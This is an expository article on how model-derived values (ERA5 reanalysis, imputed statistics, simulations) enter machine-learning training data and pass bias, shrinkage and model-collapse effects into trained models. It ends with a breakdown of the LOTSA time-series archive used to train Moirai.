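# Observed and Model-Derived Data in Training Corpora

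## What is measured and what a model fills in

Observed data come directly from an instrument, a survey answer or a count, with at most a calibration applied. Model-derived data come wholly or partly from a statistical, physical or machine-learned model. Both appear in many datasets used to train machine-learning models, such as records of past weather, price indices, wage surveys and country health statistics. The two kinds of value have the same units and format, and often appear in the same column.

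A physical model calculated the air temperature that ERA5 gives for two metres above the open Pacific at noon on a day in 1985. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It uses thermometer reports to correct two-metre temperatures only over land. Over the sea, the published value comes directly from a short weather forecast, according to *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020). That forecast started from real observations of pressure, wind and satellite-measured radiation, so the temperature still has a basis in measurement.

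Price indexes have the same problem on a smaller scale. A statistical office sends a collector to the same shop every month to record the price of the same washing machine. If the machine is out of stock in April, the office estimates its April price from the March price or from the prices of other machines. That estimate enters the index alongside prices the collector read off labels.

The origin of such numbers matters to machine learning because developers train and score models against values they treat as correct. Those values are the model's ground truth, wherever they came from. In weather forecasting, they come largely from ERA5. Most of the data-driven weather models now available were trained on it, according to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026). *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, required participants to train the AI component only on ERA5 data from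 1979 to 2014, and also used ERA5 as the reference for scoring. Its organisers acknowledged that observations poorly constrain parts of ERA5, including surface precipitation and some climate trends. A trained model has an inherited bias if it reproduces a systematic error of the model that produced its training data.

### From readings to simulations

The table arranges the main kinds of data roughly by how much a model contributes to them.

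| Kind of value | What the model contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument reading | Calibration at most | A station thermometer |
| Satellite retrieval | A calculation from measured radiation to the quantity of interest, often with prior information | Air temperature from an infrared sensor |
| Gridded analysis | Interpolation into map cells without a station | A station-based map of surface temperature |
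| Reanalysis | A physical forecast, which observations then correct | ERA5 |
| Imputed statistic | An estimate of a missing entry from other entries | A country's average blood pressure in a year without a survey |
| Pure simulation | The whole evolution of the system, given outside conditions | A climate model run |
| Output of a learned model | The whole value or text, from patterns in training data | An article by a language model |

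The order is not strict. A national wage average in which two entries in a hundred are estimates is closer to measurement than a reanalysis value from a place with no instruments nearby. ECMWF's ERA-20CM, which covers 1899 to 2010, has the format of a reanalysis but is a pure simulation. ECMWF supplied sea temperatures, sea ice and the factors that drive radiation, and the model generated the weather.

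Newer products are harder to classify. ECMWF researchers have trained a version of their AI forecasting system directly on observations and used it to generate a prototype reanalysis for 1981 to 2022. Generating the 42 years of data took one working day, according to *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* in Meteorological Technology International. In *Reanalyses in the Age of Machine Learning*, Abel, Thompson and colleagues (2026) propose reserving the word "reanalysis" for datasets that explicitly blend observations with a model through data assimilation, and they warn of a growing number of "reanalysis adjacent" products. The prototype is arguably a borderline case under their definition, because a trained network merges the observations.

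### How ERA5 is made

Data assimilation estimates the state of a system by combining a short forecast with observations, each weighted according to its assumed error. The forecast is necessary because a weather model usually has many more variables than there are observations, so the observations alone do not determine the state (Bouttier and Courtier, 1999, *Data assimilation concepts and methods*). In 1998, the state of ECMWF's model consisted of about six million numbers, and many places had no instrument nearby. A reanalysis applies one fixed data-assimilation system to decades of observations.

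ECMWF produced ERA5 by running the forecasting system it had introduced in March 2016 over past periods. The system works in twelve-hour windows, from 0900 to 2100 UTC and from 2100 to 0900 UTC. Each window begins with a short forecast, called the background forecast, which starts from the previous window's result. The system then gathers the observations made during the window. Most of them do not directly measure the model's variables. Satellites, for example, measure radiation, while the model represents temperature and humidity. A set of formulas called the observation operator therefore calculates what each instrument would have measured if the forecast had been right. Quality control removes instruments with known faults and readings implausibly far from the forecast.

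Next comes the correction. The method, called 4D-Var, adjusts the state of the atmosphere at the start of the window and lets the model run forward from there, looking for the starting state that makes this sum smallest:

J = ½ (x − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x_b) + ½ dᵀ R⁻¹ d

Here x is the adjusted state, x_b the background forecast, and d the list of differences between the observations and their calculated counterparts. B and R hold the expected errors of the forecast and of the observations. The left-hand term grows as the estimate moves away from the forecast, and the right-hand term as it moves away from the observations. Because B and R enter as inverses, a departure from either source adds less to the sum when that source's expected error is larger. ERA5's full formula has another term, which lets the system estimate instrument biases while it fits the weather. The model starts a new short forecast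 nine hours into the corrected window, and this forecast becomes the background for the next window.

The system stays fixed over the decades, but Hersbach and colleagues count about 0.75 million observations a day going into it in 1979 and about 24 million a day by January 2019, most of them satellite radiances. The forecast therefore influences the early decades more than the recent ones. In *Diagnostics (developed for operational forecast system) applied to ERA5* (2022), Mark Rodwell of ECMWF compared the background forecasts with surface-pressure readings decade by decade and found that the average corrections were larger in earlier decades. He concluded that sparse observations leave the reanalysis "at the mercy of model bias", and that in the 1980s this adds an error to its trends. The makers' choices can also create artifacts. ERA5's stratospheric temperature jumps on 1 January 2000,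 which Hersbach and colleagues trace to a change in the assumed forecast errors on that date.

The forecast's share also varies between variables within a single year. A dense network of stations, ships and buoys measures surface pressure. Rainfall comes mostly from the forecast model, because the only direct rain measurements that ERA5 assimilates are radar and gauge composites over the United States, from 2009 onwards. There are no observations to assimilate in the deep soil or in the mesosphere, more than 50 kilometres up. Users still get all of these variables on the same grid, at the same hourly steps. Abel and colleagues recommend that producers return to classifying variables by how far observations determine them, as the NCEP–NCAR reanalysis of the 1990s did with letter grades. Such a grade is a simple provenance label, a mark attached to a value or document that shows where it came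 from or how it was made.

### Weighing a forecast against a reading

ECMWF's user guide illustrates the weighting with two temperature reports for one place: 10 °C with an assumed error of 2 K, and 15 °C with an assumed error of 3 K (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius). Each report's weight is proportional to its precision, the inverse of its squared error. The weights are 9/13, or about 0.7, for the cooler report and 4/13, or about 0.3, for the warmer one, so the combined estimate is 11.5 °C. The arithmetic is the same when one of the two numbers is a forecast.

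ERA5 estimates two-metre temperature over land in a separate step from 4D-Var, with a simpler method called optimal interpolation. Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast*, give its assumed errors as 1.5 K for the background forecast and 2 K for an observation. For one station at the point of interest, the weight of the observation is

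w = 1.5² / (1.5² + 2²) = 2.25 / 6.25 = 0.36.

If the forecast is 20 °C and the station measures 27 °C, the estimate rises by 0.36 × 7, or about 2.5 K, to 22.5 °C. The published temperature is then 4.5 K below the only thermometer reading in the area.

More readings give the observations more weight. The average of five stations at the same place, with independent errors, has a squared error of 4/5 = 0.8. Their joint weight is 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.8), or 0.74, and if all five report 27 °C, the estimate rises by about 5.2 K, to 25.2 °C. This calculation requires the errors to be independent. If the five stations share a fault, averaging does not remove it, and the formula gives them far too much weight.

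The scheme uses the 50 nearest stations and gives less weight to those farther away or at a different altitude. It also discards any reading that differs from the forecast by more than 7.5 °C, so a lone reading 7 °C above the forecast raises the mapped temperature by 2.5 °C, while one 8 °C above has no effect. If a station has no report for the hour, the scheme uses one from up to three hours earlier or later. This rule caused a recurring warm error in ERA5 over the Ethiopian Highlands.

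The weights are the best possible only if both sources err equally often in each direction. Suppose the forecast is always 3 K too cold at some place and the stations there have no bias. With one station, 64 per cent of the error, or 1.9 K, remains in the reanalysis. With five stations 0.8 K remains, and with none the whole 3 K does. More generally, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* that assimilation treats the forecast as unbiased, so the model's systematic errors pass into the reanalysis wherever observations constrain it only weakly.

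### Imputation

Imputation fills in a missing value with an estimate from other data. Most of the many statistical methods for it are variations on three simple ideas, and the washing machine can illustrate all three. In this example, its price is 500 euros in March and missing for April.

The office can carry the last price forward and enter 500 euros again, which assumes that the price did not change. If the machine returns in May at 520 euros, the record will show no increase in April and a 4 per cent rise in May, although the price may have risen gradually. Statistical offices have carried rents forward in the same way.

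It can also look at similar cases. If the prices of other washing machines rose 2 per cent in April, the office enters 510 euros. Surveys often fill a gap with the answer of a similar respondent, called the donor. A worker who declines to state a wage receives the wage of another worker of the same age, occupation and region. The method works if people who do not answer resemble those who do. If the best-paid workers in each occupation are the most likely to refuse, the filled-in wages tend to be too low.

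The office can also fit a regression, a formula that predicts price from capacity, brand and energy use in the complete records, and enter its prediction for this machine, perhaps 518 euros. Real prices scatter around the formula's predictions, so a column of regression estimates varies less than the true prices would. This is a form of shrinkage, the tendency of predicted values to lie closer to the average than the true values do. Statisticians can restore the scatter by adding random noise to each prediction, but this does not make any single entry more accurate.

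So one machine can have an April price of 500, 510 or 518 euros, and no shop charged any of them.

*Bayesian Estimation of Population-Level Trends in Measures of Health Status* (Finucane, Paciorek and colleagues, 2014) used a large statistical model to estimate worldwide trends in blood pressure from patchy surveys of uneven quality. Where a country had little data, the model drew on other years and age groups, related variables, and other countries in the region. Like data assimilation, the method weighs scattered evidence by its uncertainty and produces a complete set of estimates. It also gives a range of plausible values for each one. A user who keeps only the central estimate loses that range and overlooks the assumption that a country with few surveys resembles its neighbours.

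### Whether a reanalysis is an observation

Researchers often call reanalysis data observations and use them as they would use observations. In *Reanalyses and Observations* (2016), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker asked how the two are supposed to differ and examined four possible answers.

Parker rejects one proposed difference between reanalyses and observations, that scientists infer a reanalysis with the help of theory but read observations directly off an instrument. A rain gauge loses part of its catch to the wind, so meteorologists correct the reading with an equation for wind loss. They can obtain relative humidity from two thermometers, a barometer and a formula. The historian Paul Edwards had made a similar argument in *A Vast Machine* (2010), a history of climate science, that global climate data exist only because models correct, convert and combine scattered local readings.

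Parker accepts that reanalyses, unlike ordinary measurements, rely on forecasts, but sees no reason why this should make reanalyses less accurate, since their accuracy depends on how good the forecast is. Other datasets also fill gaps in the observations. Well-known station-based temperature datasets, which are generally called observational, estimate values for places without a thermometer by interpolating from stations that are sometimes far away.

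Parker considers calibration the important difference. A manufacturer can test a thermometer against a reference and state its accuracy, for example within 0.15 °C. Nobody has a reference copy of the whole atmosphere to test a reanalysis against, so its errors are less well understood. This difference does not always hold, since many observations lack a sound error estimate, and some reanalysis variables are very accurate in regions with many stations. Her best example is the Twentieth Century Reanalysis, which did not assimilate thermometer readings from land stations. Its makers compared its land temperatures with those readings and found that the two agreed rather well on land warming. The remaining differences were somewhat larger than the stated uncertainties allowed, which suggests that those uncertainties were too small, especially for the reanalysis.

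Hoffman, Privé and Bourassa (2017), in *Comments on “Reanalyses and Observations”*, replied that treating all such data as one kind, differing only in degree, is not useful in practice. They compare a measurement to a fossil, a satellite retrieval to a museum skeleton with some reconstructed bones, and an analysis to a computer animation of the living dinosaur. They also note that a thermometer measures the air at one spot, while a reanalysis value represents the average over a grid cell. In ERA5, a cell is about 31 kilometres wide. ERA5 assumes an error of 2 K for readings from instruments accurate to a fraction of a degree, mostly to account for the expected difference between the spot and the cell average.

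The combined estimate can be more accurate for the cell than the reading. With ERA5's assumed errors of 1.5 K and 2 K, the weighted average has an expected error of 1.2 K, lower than either source's. This holds only if the assumed errors are right and neither source is biased. A farmer who wants to know whether there was frost in one particular valley should still trust a thermometer there, because the combined estimate describes the whole cell.

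Hoffman and colleagues also list phenomena that reanalyses misrepresent. Two studies found that reanalyses contained only about half of the observed polar lows, which are small hurricane-like storms of the far north. A third found that reanalyses overestimated weak winds over the Southern Ocean and underestimated strong ones, another case of shrinkage. These studies predate ERA5 and their figures do not apply to it, but the causes Hoffman and colleagues name, such as too few observations, limited resolution and imperfect forecast models, apply to any reanalysis.

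Hoffman and colleagues write that they agree with Parker on almost everything. Parker is right that a value's origin does not establish how accurate it is, but the origin does give some indication of what kind of errors to expect, which may matter more for machine learning. A faulty thermometer usually affects only one place, although groups of instruments can share an error. An error in a forecast model can extend over a whole region and recur whenever similar weather does. A learning algorithm cannot easily distinguish such a regular error from the weather itself.

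## What theory says a learner takes from model-derived data

How much of a regular error passes into a trained model depends on what the training minimises. This is usually squared error, the average of (target − prediction)² over all training cases. Cases with identical inputs receive the same prediction, and the squared error is smallest when that prediction is the average of their targets. If three such cases have targets of 18, 20 and 25 °C, the squared errors add up to 26 when the model predicts their average, 21 °C, and to 29 when it predicts 20 °C.

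Now let each target t be the true value y plus an error e. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

best prediction = E[t | x] = E[y | x] + E[e | x]

where E[· | x] means the average over all cases with inputs x. The last term is the inherited bias. Errors that average zero for every set of inputs disappear from it, given enough data. An error that the inputs predict remains in full. If a reanalysis is 3 K too cold on winter nights over one plateau, and the inputs include place, date and hour, then a perfectly trained model is also 3 K too cold there on winter nights.

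Often only some of the targets are wrong, and the inputs don't indicate which. If one target in ten is 3 K too cold and the rest are right, the targets are on average 0.3 K too cold, and so are the model's predictions everywhere. In general, an error of size e that occurs unpredictably with probability p shifts the prediction by p times e.

Better inputs do not necessarily help. Suppose the faulty tenth of the targets all lie in the mountains and altitude is one of the learner's inputs. Its predictions will then be 3 K too cold in the mountains and correct elsewhere. The average bias is still 0.3 K, but the mean squared bias rises from 0.09 to 0.9 K² because the learner can reproduce the error exactly where it occurs. Training on absolute error instead of squared error makes the best prediction the median of the targets with the same inputs. Rare, scattered errors barely change that median,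 but an error shared by most of those targets remains.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, worked out what this means for growing datasets. They studied linear regression with d inputs and n training cases, a fraction p of which had labels from a wrong formula. When n is much larger than d, the squared error against the truth is approximately

σ² d/n + p²c²

where σ² is the noise in the labels and c² the mean squared difference between the wrong formula and the right one. The second term is the p times e rule, squared. With d = 100, σ² = c² = 1 and a tenth of the labels wrong, the first term falls from 0.1 at a thousand cases to 0.01 at ten thousand, and keeps falling. The second stays at 0.01 however many cases there are.

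Dohmatob and colleagues stress that even 1 per cent of model-derived data can stop larger datasets from helping. In the same example, 1 per cent puts the floor at 0.0001, which would hardly matter until the dataset reached about a million cases. Their experiments with small neural networks on images of handwritten digits showed the same flattening, which went away only as the share of model-generated labels approached zero.

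Observed data can pass on errors in the same way. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) discusses a model trained to predict diabetes, with survey answers about diagnosis as its labels. If 12 per cent of a group have diabetes but a quarter of those have never been diagnosed, a well-trained model will put the group's risk at 9 per cent.

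### Why more data does not reveal a systematic error

A learner's training targets contain only the sum of truth and error. If the targets for some place and hour average 19 °C, the truth may be 19 °C with no error, 22 °C with an error of −3 K, or 17 °C with an error of +2 K. All three produce the same training data. More generally, subtracting any function of the inputs from the truth and adding it to the error leaves the targets unchanged. Statisticians therefore say that the two parts are not identifiable. More cases would make the estimate of the 19 °C average more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about how it splits into truth and error.

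Testing on held-out data does not reveal an inherited bias if those data come from the same source as the training data. If the true temperature is 22 °C but the targets average 19 °C, the bias adds about 9 to the mean squared error of a model that predicts 22 °C and nothing to that of a model that predicts 19 °C, so the test favours the biased model.

Separating the two parts requires independent observations or an assumption about the error, for example that it averages zero or is the same across a region. Such assumptions are often reasonable, but the model-derived data alone cannot confirm them.

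### Weighting a noisy source and a biased one

Suppose a thermometer has no bias and a random error of 2 K, and a reanalysis has a random error of only 1 K but is always 3 K too cold. A combined estimate gives the reanalysis a weight λ and the thermometer 1 − λ. If the random errors are independent, the expected squared error is

λ²(μ² + σ_b²) + (1 − λ)² σ_u²

where μ is the bias of the reanalysis, σ_b its random error and σ_u that of the thermometer. It is smallest at

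λ* = σ_u² / (μ² + σ_b² + σ_u²).

*Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general form of this result, which also allows for correlated errors. Here λ* is 4/(9 + 1 + 4), or 0.29, and the expected squared error is 2.9, compared with 4 for the thermometer alone. Standard data assimilation leaves out the bias μ, so it would give the reanalysis a weight of 4/5. The expected squared error would then be 6.6, which is worse than using the thermometer alone.

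The biased source loses its value as observations accumulate. With a hundred independent thermometer readings of the same quantity, σ_u² falls to 0.04 and the best weight on the reanalysis falls to 0.004. Dohmatob and colleagues also conclude that, in regression, the best weight on the biased cases goes to zero as the data grow, when the learner knows the origin of every case.

All this requires knowing μ. The natural estimate is the difference between the two sources, but Oberst and colleagues point out that this difference contains the random errors of both. In the example, its error is √(4 + 1), or 2.2 K, which is larger than the thermometer's own error. Oberst and colleagues also show that no rule for combining the sources can beat using the unbiased source alone for every possible bias. In one of their simulations, with equally noisy sources, a simple rule that estimated the bias from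 the difference helped as long as the bias was below about two standard errors. It did the most harm when the bias was around three to five standard errors, which is large enough to matter but still hard to detect.

A provenance label becomes useful when the same bias recurs at many sites. If 400 sites have both a thermometer and a reanalysis value, the average difference gives the bias to within about 0.11 K (2.2/√400). The learner can then correct the reanalysis at other sites, if the bias is the same there. Without labels, the learner trains on an undifferentiated mixture of the two sources and predicts values halfway between them.

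Labels are much less useful without overlap. Suppose all the thermometers are in valleys and average 22 °C, while all the reanalysis values are for mountains and average 16 °C. The labels distinguish the two sources, but the 6 K gap could come from altitude, bias or both. Even with overlap, the data show only that the sources disagree by 3 K. Determining which is right requires other evidence, such as a calibration record.

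A developer can also supply the label as an ordinary input. The model can then learn a separate answer for each origin, and a user can request the "observed" answer. Where the training data contain no similar observed cases, that answer is an extrapolation. Developers have tried such labels in training experiments, mostly with language models.

### Predictions vary less than the truth

Model-derived values can be right on average and still mislead a learner, because of shrinkage. Take an hourly wage y and its ideal prediction ŷ = E[y | x], the average wage of everyone with the same age, occupation and region. The remainder u = y − ŷ averages zero within every such group, so it is uncorrelated with ŷ, and the variances add up:

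Var(y) = Var(ŷ) + Var(u).

R-squared is the share of the variance that the prediction explains, 1 − Var(u)/Var(y). Substituting gives

Var(ŷ) = R² Var(y).

If wages have a standard deviation of 10 euros and R² is 0.6, the variance falls from 100 to 60 and the standard deviation to 7.7 euros.

*Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (Lee and Chen, 2026) derives how linear regression pulls predictions for individual cases toward the mean. If R² is 0.6, workers who earn 20 euros above the mean are predicted, on average, to earn only R² × 20, or 12 euros, above it, and workers 20 euros below the mean are predicted to earn 12 euros below it. The predictions are therefore biased among workers with the same true wage, even though they are unbiased among workers with the same characteristics.

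Suppose an analyst now uses the predicted wages as outcomes, and the true wages of two groups differ by 2 euros. Lee and Chen show that the estimated difference shrinks by the same factor, to 1.20 euros, if group membership is related to the prediction only through the true wage. If group membership was one of the predictors in the regression, the estimated difference is the full 2 euros, because the remainder u is uncorrelated with every predictor. If a training course assigned places by lottery and raised wages without changing anyone's age, occupation or region, wages predicted from those three variables would show no effect.

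Predicted values do less damage as inputs than as outcomes. Hyslop and Imbens (2001), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, show that an optimal prediction causes no bias when used as an input in a simple regression, but pulls the estimated effect towards zero when used as the outcome. Ordinary measurement noise does more damage in the inputs. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) describes how noisy inputs flatten the fitted slope. If the true input values have a variance of 100 and the noise has a variance of 25, the fitted slope is 100/125, or 0.8, times the correct slope.

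| Kind of value | Used as outcome | Used as input |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement with random noise | Slope correct, more scatter | Slope too flat |
| Ideal prediction | Slope often too flat | Slope correct, less precise |

The result in the bottom right-hand cell holds only if the predictors affect the outcome through the true value alone. If a predictor also affects the outcome directly, or if the errors are correlated, the estimate can be too high or too low, as Hyslop and Imbens noted in an earlier version of their work.

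Shrinkage can improve estimates of individual values. *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) analyses estimates of how much individual schools in Charlotte-Metcklenburg, North Carolina, raise their pupils' test scores. The raw estimates for elementary schools have a standard deviation of 0.121 and an average standard error of 0.052. If every estimate had that standard error, the true effects would have a standard deviation of about 0.109, and the best guess for each school would be 0.82 times as far from the mean as its raw estimate. These shrunken guesses would have a standard deviation of 0.099, so they would vary less than the true effects, while the raw estimates vary more.

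Hull and Kolesár recommend shrunken values for decisions about many individual schools, such as which ones to reform. They recommend the raw estimates for finding out how much schools differ, or whether some characteristic goes along with better teaching. New York City publishes shrunken scores on a website for parents. These scores are better suited to parents choosing a school than to analysts or learning algorithms that use them as outcomes.

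Lee and Chen propose a regression that forces the average prediction to rise one for one with the truth. In the wage example, this stretches each prediction's distance from the mean by 1/0.6 and raises the mean squared error from 40 to 67, so the same predictions cannot both meet this condition and minimize squared error. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) tests related corrections on wealth maps made from satellite images.

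### Counting imputed values as evidence

Imputation also makes a dataset look more informative than it is. Suppose a survey asks 100 workers for their wage and 60 answer, with a standard deviation of 10 euros. The average of the 60 answers has a standard error of 10/√60, or 1.29 euros. If the office enters that average for the other 40 workers, the standard deviation of the completed column drops to about 7.7 euros. A user who treats the column as 100 real answers will calculate a standard error of 7.7/√100, or 0.77 euros. Adding random noise to the imputed wages restores the standard deviation to 10 euros, but the calculated standard error is then 1.00 euro, which is still too small because the 40 imputed wages add no information to the 60 answers.

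The statistician Donald Rubin's solution was multiple imputation. The office produces several completed datasets instead of one. For each, it first draws a plausible set of values for the imputation formula itself, since 60 answers do not determine it exactly, and then draws the missing wages from that formula. The user runs the same analysis on all m datasets and combines the results:

total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) B

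W is the average squared standard error within the datasets, and B is the variance of the estimates between them. In this example, W is about 1.00 and B is about 0.67. With 20 datasets, the total variance is 1.70, which gives a standard error of 1.30 euros, close to the correct 1.29.

Multiple imputation does not remove the bias that arises when the best-paid workers are the least likely to answer. If a developer stacks all 20 completed datasets together and trains one model to minimise squared error, the model averages the imputed values and loses their spread. Training a separate model on each dataset and comparing the predictions preserves that spread.

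### Predicting a target from the inputs that made it

A model that learns from imputed wages may also look more accurate than it is. If the office imputed wages from age, occupation and region, a learner with those three inputs can learn the office's formula and predict the imputed wages almost perfectly. If 30 per cent of the wages are imputed and the learner explains 60 per cent of the variance in the observed wages, it will appear to explain 68 per cent when scored on the whole column.

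In *False perfection in machine prediction*, Hagmann and Riezler (2021) studied the extreme case, in which a fixed rule produces every target. Hospitals grade liver failure from 0 to 4 based only on the level of bilirubin in the blood. Hagmann and Riezler trained a neural network to predict this grade from 45 clinical measurements of intensive-care patients, including bilirubin. The network was right 98.1 per cent of the time, but all it had learned about liver disease was the published thresholds.

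To test for circularity, the analyst first fits models to different sets of inputs and looks for the smallest set that explains the target almost perfectly. The models are flexible but readable, and they add up a separate curve for each input. The analyst then adds the remaining inputs and checks whether their curves go flat. In the liver data, bilirubin alone explained 100 per cent of the variation. Four other measurements explained 26 per cent without bilirubin and contributed nothing once it was included.

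A model can fail badly in use if the input that defines its target is missing. In a second example, the task was to predict whether an earlier patent was relevant to a new one, and the dataset's makers had derived relevance from citations. A network with access to the citations scored 100 per cent on F1, a measure of accuracy. When Hagmann and Riezler blanked out the citations in the test data, its score fell to zero. A network trained without citations scored 75.9 per cent.

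The test works best when a few inputs fully determine the target. If only some of the targets are imputed, as in the wage example, no set of inputs fully determines them all, and the signal is weaker. A provenance label would let the developer score the model on the observed cases alone, but even this is not always enough. Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, warn that imputation can carry information from the test data into training, for instance when the office fits its formula to both the training and test data.

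### Training repeatedly on model output

If a learner has taken over errors from another model and its own output then becomes training data for a successor, errors can build up over the generations, a process known as model collapse. Researchers distinguish real data, which come from the true source, from synthetic data, which a model generated. When each generation learns only from the previous one's output, quality can decline without limit. Much of the recent theory is about how much real data it takes to prevent this.

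Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give an exact answer for a simple case. The model estimates the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution. In every round, a new batch of real and synthetic samples joins all the earlier data, and the model is fitted to the whole pool without knowing which samples are which. The estimates converge to the truth if and only if

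Σ (new real samples in round t ÷ size of the pool after round t) = ∞.

Any fixed share of real data in the new batches satisfies this condition, however small. The share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. With batches of constant size, a share that falls like 1/log t satisfies the condition, but one that falls like 1/√t does not. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) derives the same condition for models that learn the probabilities of different outputs in a given context. With unlimited samples, a round removes a tenth of these models' remaining error if new real data makes up a tenth of the enlarged pool.

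If the pool keeps the original real data but never receives more, the error in the estimates stays bounded but does not shrink to zero. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its initial value. In this setting, the estimates can return to the truth only if the pool receives new real data.

Recovery can be extremely slow when most of each new batch is synthetic. When less than half is synthetic, the error falls at the same rate as with purely real data. At 90 per cent, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99 per cent it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. With a million samples in the pool and 90 to 95 per cent of each batch synthetic, using labels to pick out the real samples would increase the effective sample size about a thousandfold. Experiments with an image generator largely followed the theory, although at high synthetic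 shares the images stopped improving after a while.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) calculates the best weights for a developer who can tell real data from synthetic but has to discard old data after each round. With equal amounts of both, the real data should get a weight of 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Pooling the data gives the real data a weight of 0.5 and makes the squared error of the estimated mean about 8 per cent higher than with the best weight. With ten synthetic samples for each real one, the best weight for the real data is 0.27, while pooling gives them 0.09 and nearly doubles the squared error.

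These results concern models whose errors are mostly due to chance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that chance errors push successive models back and forth, whereas a biased method moves them steadily in one direction. Suppose every model adds an error of 0.1 K, in the same direction, to what it learned, and half of each new training set is real data. By the p times e rule, each model inherits half of its predecessor's error and adds another 0.1 K, so the error settles at 0.2 K. If only a tenth of the data is real, it settles at 1 K. If the developer instead keeps all earlier data and adds equal batches of pure model output, the error in the pool is about 0.2 K after ten rounds and 0.4 K after a hundred, and it keeps growing at a slowing rate.

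*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds such a drift in diffusion models, which many image generators use. One systematic error in how they generate samples is enough to move them away from the true distribution, even when every training round includes fresh real data. A weather model retrained on its own analyses would face the same problem if its forecasts had a consistent bias.

Researchers still disagree about whether keeping old data prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) lists several proofs that it keeps the error bounded and an argument that it only delays the decline. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues say a model has collapsed if more data no longer improve it, while other authors use the term for errors that grow without limit. The necessary share of real data is also unsettled. In *Preventing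 Model Collapse* (2026), Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues argue that an earlier minimum can become meaningless for models with very many possible outputs, and they derive a different one.

For language models, the kind of synthetic text appears to matter as well as the amount. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examined a single round of training and found that synthetic text did not necessarily harm performance. Most of the benefits came from model-written paraphrases of existing documents. Textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch often made results worse, even when most of the training mixture was natural text. A paraphrase takes most of its content from the original document, so the model has fewer opportunities to add errors.

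## How much model-derived data corpora contain and whether it is marked

In these formulas, the share of model-derived data determines how much error a trained model keeps. Developers seldom publish that share, but a reader can work it out for a few public corpora from their lists of contents. One of the most detailed lists is for LOTSA, the Large-scale Open Time Series Archive. Researchers at Salesforce assembled it to train Moirai, a model meant to forecast any series of numbers, from electricity demand to flu cases, without further training. *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers* (Woo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists the number of series, time points and variables for every dataset in the archive.

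### The contents of LOTSA

ERA5, CMIP6 and Buildings-900K, three of LOTSA's largest datasets, are entirely model-derived. The CMIP6 data come from an international comparison of climate models and are pure simulation, so their weather does not match that of any actual day. Buildings-900K contains the simulated energy use of about 900,000 buildings. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts.

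| Part of LOTSA | Time points (billions) | Variables | Values (billions) | Share of time points | Share of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 2.1 | 45 | 96.6 | 8% | 42% |
| CMIP6 | 2.0 | 53 | 104.6 | 7% | 45% |
| Buildings-900K | 15.7 | 1 | 15.7 | 57% | 7% |
| Everything else | 7.8 | varies | 14.2 | 28% | 6% |
| Total | 27.6 | | 231.1 | 100% | 100% |

The two sets of shares differ because one time point can hold many values. ERA5 has 45 variables for each hour and grid cell, which together count as one observation in LOTSA. ERA5 and CMIP6 make up 87 per cent of the archive's values but 15 per cent of its time points. Buildings-900K brings the model-derived share of values to 94 per cent and accounts for more than half of the time points.

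The remaining 6 per cent of values are not all measurements either. Almost a third are Californian traffic counts. The state's monitoring system fills in missing readings when road sensors fail, and it publishes the percentage of lane readings that were observed with each five-minute record. LOTSA stores a single variable for this dataset and no accompanying information, so its users cannot tell which counts were filled in.

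### From the archive to the training run

Moirai's training proportions differed from both sets of percentages. For each training example, the system first picked a sub-dataset at random, with probability equal to its weight. That weight was the sub-dataset's share of all time points, capped at 0.001 and then rescaled so that all the weights added up to one. Any sub-dataset with more than about 27.6 million time points reached the cap, so Buildings-900K, with 15.7 billion, had the same weight as a set of taxi records with 55 million.

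If ERA5 and CMIP6 each count as one sub-dataset, they supply about 7 per cent of the draws between them, and Buildings-900K supplies about 4 per cent. If the archive stores ERA5 and CMIP6 in pieces and the limit applies to each piece, their share is much larger. Woo and colleagues do not say how they were stored, but a later inventory suggests they were in pieces. *Mix, Don't Pick* (Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) reports 33 six-hourly and 31 hourly climate datasets in a pool derived from LOTSA, while LOTSA's own tables list one six-hourly and two hourly. These numbers fit a CMIP6 dataset divided into 33 five-year pieces and an ERA5 dataset divided into 30 one-year pieces. With all 63 pieces at the limit, the two sources would supply about 70 per cent of the draws, so the share of reanalysis and climate simulation in Moirai's training could differ tenfold depending on how the files were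 stored.

Moirai also cannot inherit every kind of error in these data, because it normalises each series, removing its average level and overall scale. This step eliminates a constant cold bias of 3 K, as well as shrinkage that affects a whole series equally. Errors in the shape of a series remain, such as simulated days that are smoother than real ones or an afternoon peak that comes two hours early.

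Training on the large archive, LOTSA, improved the forecasts. When Woo and colleagues trained the smallest Moirai on two older collections alone, its error on a standard benchmark, relative to a naive forecast, was 0.809, compared with 0.655 when trained on LOTSA. LOTSA adds measured traffic and computing data as well as reanalysis and simulations, so this comparison does not show which of these additions helped.

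### Later time-series corpora

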